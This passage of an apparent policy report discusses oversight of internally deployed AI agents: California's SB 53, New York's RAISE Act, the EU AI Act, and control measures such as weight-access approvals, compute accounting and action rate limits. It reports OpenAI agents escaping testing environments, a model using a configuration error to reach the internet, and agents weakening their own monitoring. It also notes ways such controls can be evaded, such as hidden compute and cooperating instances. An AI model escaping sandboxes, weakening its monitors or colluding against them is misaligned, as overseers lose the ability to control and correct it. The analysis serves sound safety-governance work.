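The main objection is that such rules would slow useful work, including research meant to make AI safe. Safety researchers often need the newest model with full access to tools, the combination a cautious company restricts first. When OpenAI tightened its research environments, it delayed alignment experiments along with everything else, even though it gave them priority. Requiring every company to test a model before any employee could use it would delay legitimate research by the length of the test.

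This objection applies more to some kinds of oversight than others. Adler's minimum doesn't delay work, because companies can read the logs afterward. Reading them afterward also seems to find things that people miss. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI's early monitor, which read sessions only after they ended, caught every incident employees had reported and others they had not. Employees lose some privacy because the monitor also reads their side of the conversation, although SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that people see only the exchanges it flags.

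### What the law requires now

In a 2025 review of more than 20 passed and proposed US and EU laws, Stix and colleagues found that "deploy" could usually mean more than a public or commercial release. Some texts explicitly mentioned internal use. California's transparency law can apply before a company starts selling a model to the public, contrary to Wiblin's statement in May 2026 that the transparency laws in California, New York and the EU apply only from that point.

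California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of those risks, by default every three months.

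SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, including when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Developers must report such deception if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own published framework.

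New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so its framework requirement should also cover internal use. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

The EU's AI Act is less clear about purely internal models. Its duties for the most powerful general-purpose models fall on providers that place them on the EU market. The Act's recitals explain how to interpret it, and one exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's products might not qualify for this exemption. Once a model is on the market, the provider must assess serious risks from its development as well as its use.

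The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control and are asked to protect a model's weights against insiders, including models that try to copy themselves out.

None of these laws requires a company to monitor a minimum share of its internal work or specifies which actions must wait for a check. Under SB 53, a company could legally drop a slow check if its framework had not promised that check and the company still managed the risk as the framework described. The law makes it harder to drop oversight secretly, but does little to stop a company from promising less oversight in the first place.

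A court could order OpenAI to adopt safeguards. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped testing environments. The state is seeking such an order, according to a related item in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### Ways to narrow the difference

Companies would be less tempted to drop oversight if it slowed honest work less. Four measures could help with this, or make defection slower and easier to catch:

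| Measure | Monitored workers | Defecting instances | Detection window | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block only irreversible actions and review the rest afterwards | Faster | Slower only at irreversible steps | Shorter only if the review is prompt | Other harm continues until the review |
| Require several people to approve access to weights | Almost unaffected | Slower, and sometimes stopped | Shorter if approvers report odd requests | Staff time and delays to some research |
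| Account for all computing power | Unaffected unless the system fails | Less able to grow | Shorter | Engineering work and accidental stops |
| Limit the rate of high-risk actions | Slower when they need many at once | Much slower | Unchanged, but less happens within it | Delays in emergencies |

Blocking only irreversible actions would speed up honest workers the most. If half-hour human approvals apply to one step in a thousand instead of one in fifty, the speed ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.06. Auto mode works in much the same way. Its classifier is meant to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Inside Anthropic, it once blocked commands that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, a far greater loss than an agent's few seconds of waiting.

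It is hard to know which actions can be undone. A company can reverse a harmful code change only if somebody discovers the harm, and it can't recall data that has been sent outside the company. Under Anthropic's rules, the classifier should therefore never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Everything else depends on the later review, which is hard to trust because companies usually monitor a model with their own models, sometimes with a copy of the same one. Wiblin compares this to setting a spy to catch a spy. A company can test such a monitor by planting made-up examples of misconduct among the records and checking whether the monitor flags them. As of May, Wiblin thought companies were not yet doing this on a large scale because they did not regard collusion between models as a current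 problem.

Several companies already require more than one person to approve access to weights, but practice varied when Wiblin described it in May 2026:

| Company | Approval for access to weights, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two people |
| OpenAI | Two people |
| Google DeepMind | Planned approval by several people, unclear whether in place |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek | No such protection publicly known |

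OpenAI said in August that it was further tightening access to weights. This costs little because most workers never need the weights. If an agent could fool one approver in ten, it could fool two independent approvers only once in a hundred requests. But people may check less carefully when they expect a colleague to check too, and Claude Code users approve 97% of what they see.

Approval also doesn't address a large part of the problem, because an internal rogue deployment doesn't have to take the weights anywhere. It may not even need to read them if it can send work to a model the company is already running. To catch that, a company has to know what all its chips are doing.

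OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central register that the company has built to connect every research workload in which a model produces output. The register can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. In 35 seconds, an instance would finish one more step at 30 seconds a step, or 11 at three seconds a step. If Control Room goes down, the models stop too. This is safer than letting them run unregistered, but it means one fault can interrupt a lot of honest work.

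Even very good accounting can miss a small deployment. If a company can explain 99% of its computing, the remaining 1% could contain ten deployments that each use 0.1%. Accounting alone also would not have exposed the agents in July, because OpenAI had launched them and their computing was authorised. It works best against instances that nobody started on purpose. Companies have to catch the others by reading what they do.

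An hourly limit on high-risk actions would apply to every instance, whether or not anyone suspected it. If the limit were six, a worker that needs two an hour would be unaffected. A defecting instance that needs 60 would take about ten hours instead of half an hour, which gives reviewers time to read the record. The company would have to enforce the limit at the systems the instances try to reach, because a rogue deployment could ignore a limit in its own software.

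If instances cooperate, sixty of them could take one action each and finish within a minute, so the company would also need a limit for the whole group, as the July attack involving hundreds of agents suggests. A group limit is harder to set because, if it is too low, honest workers will use it up, and those that should be repairing a security hole may have to wait with the rest. The company could raise the limit during an emergency, but people would then have to decide quickly what counts as one.

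### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

OpenAI used several of these measures in response to the July attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, confirmed the stronger sandboxes, tighter internet controls and wider monitoring that the company had announced earlier that month. OpenAI had already quarantined the weights of the research model that did most of the damage.

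OpenAI also committed to shaping the agents' motives, by rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and by training them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. If this works, it could reduce the need for checks without slowing the work.

OpenAI also promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules address the mishandled alert in June. In the long run, it wanted the most severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

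By the autumn, OpenAI had reported progress on most of this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework, and described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

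On 20 September, OpenAI's monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and stopped evaluating them, until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap. In July, it had learned of the damage only after another company announced an attack. This time its own monitors found the problem, but the new environments still had security gaps two months after the attack.

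On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described training environments with no live connection to the internet. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and resumed frontier training with stronger defences. By 18 November it was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools, including the kind of work it had only partly monitored in the summer. If a frontier research model reaches the internet, the system now automatically pauses the work and alerts security staff.

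That automatic pause may help more than the 35-second stop. Because it needs no decision, it removes nearly all of the half-hour delay that the August rule allows for staff to assess a severe alert, and it slows honest workers only when there is a false alarm.

Before employees can use a new model outside the research environment, OpenAI also tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. It has held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI acknowledges the effect on release dates and does not claim its environments are impossible to breach.

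Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. In the October cases, agents weakened their own monitoring even after the August promises, so better coverage had not solved the problem by then. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz credited the company's plan with some good practical steps but thought it treated a deep problem as a mostly routine one. He had warned in July that a company that keeps patching one fault after another is sitting on a time bomb.

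OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. This could make oversight cheaper as models improve and leave human reviewers with much less to review. But any defecting instance among the defenders would be unusually well placed, so the company would have to spend some of the savings on checking the defenders.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, asks governments to impose safety and security requirements on AI developers, and to support a slower pace through joint action by the leading companies and government incentives. A two-week pause sets a company back much less if its rivals pause too. OpenAI would obviously benefit if its rivals took on burdens it already carries, but a common rule would also protect a careful company from a careless one. As of October, OpenAI had not yet published detailed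 proposals for how such pacing would work.
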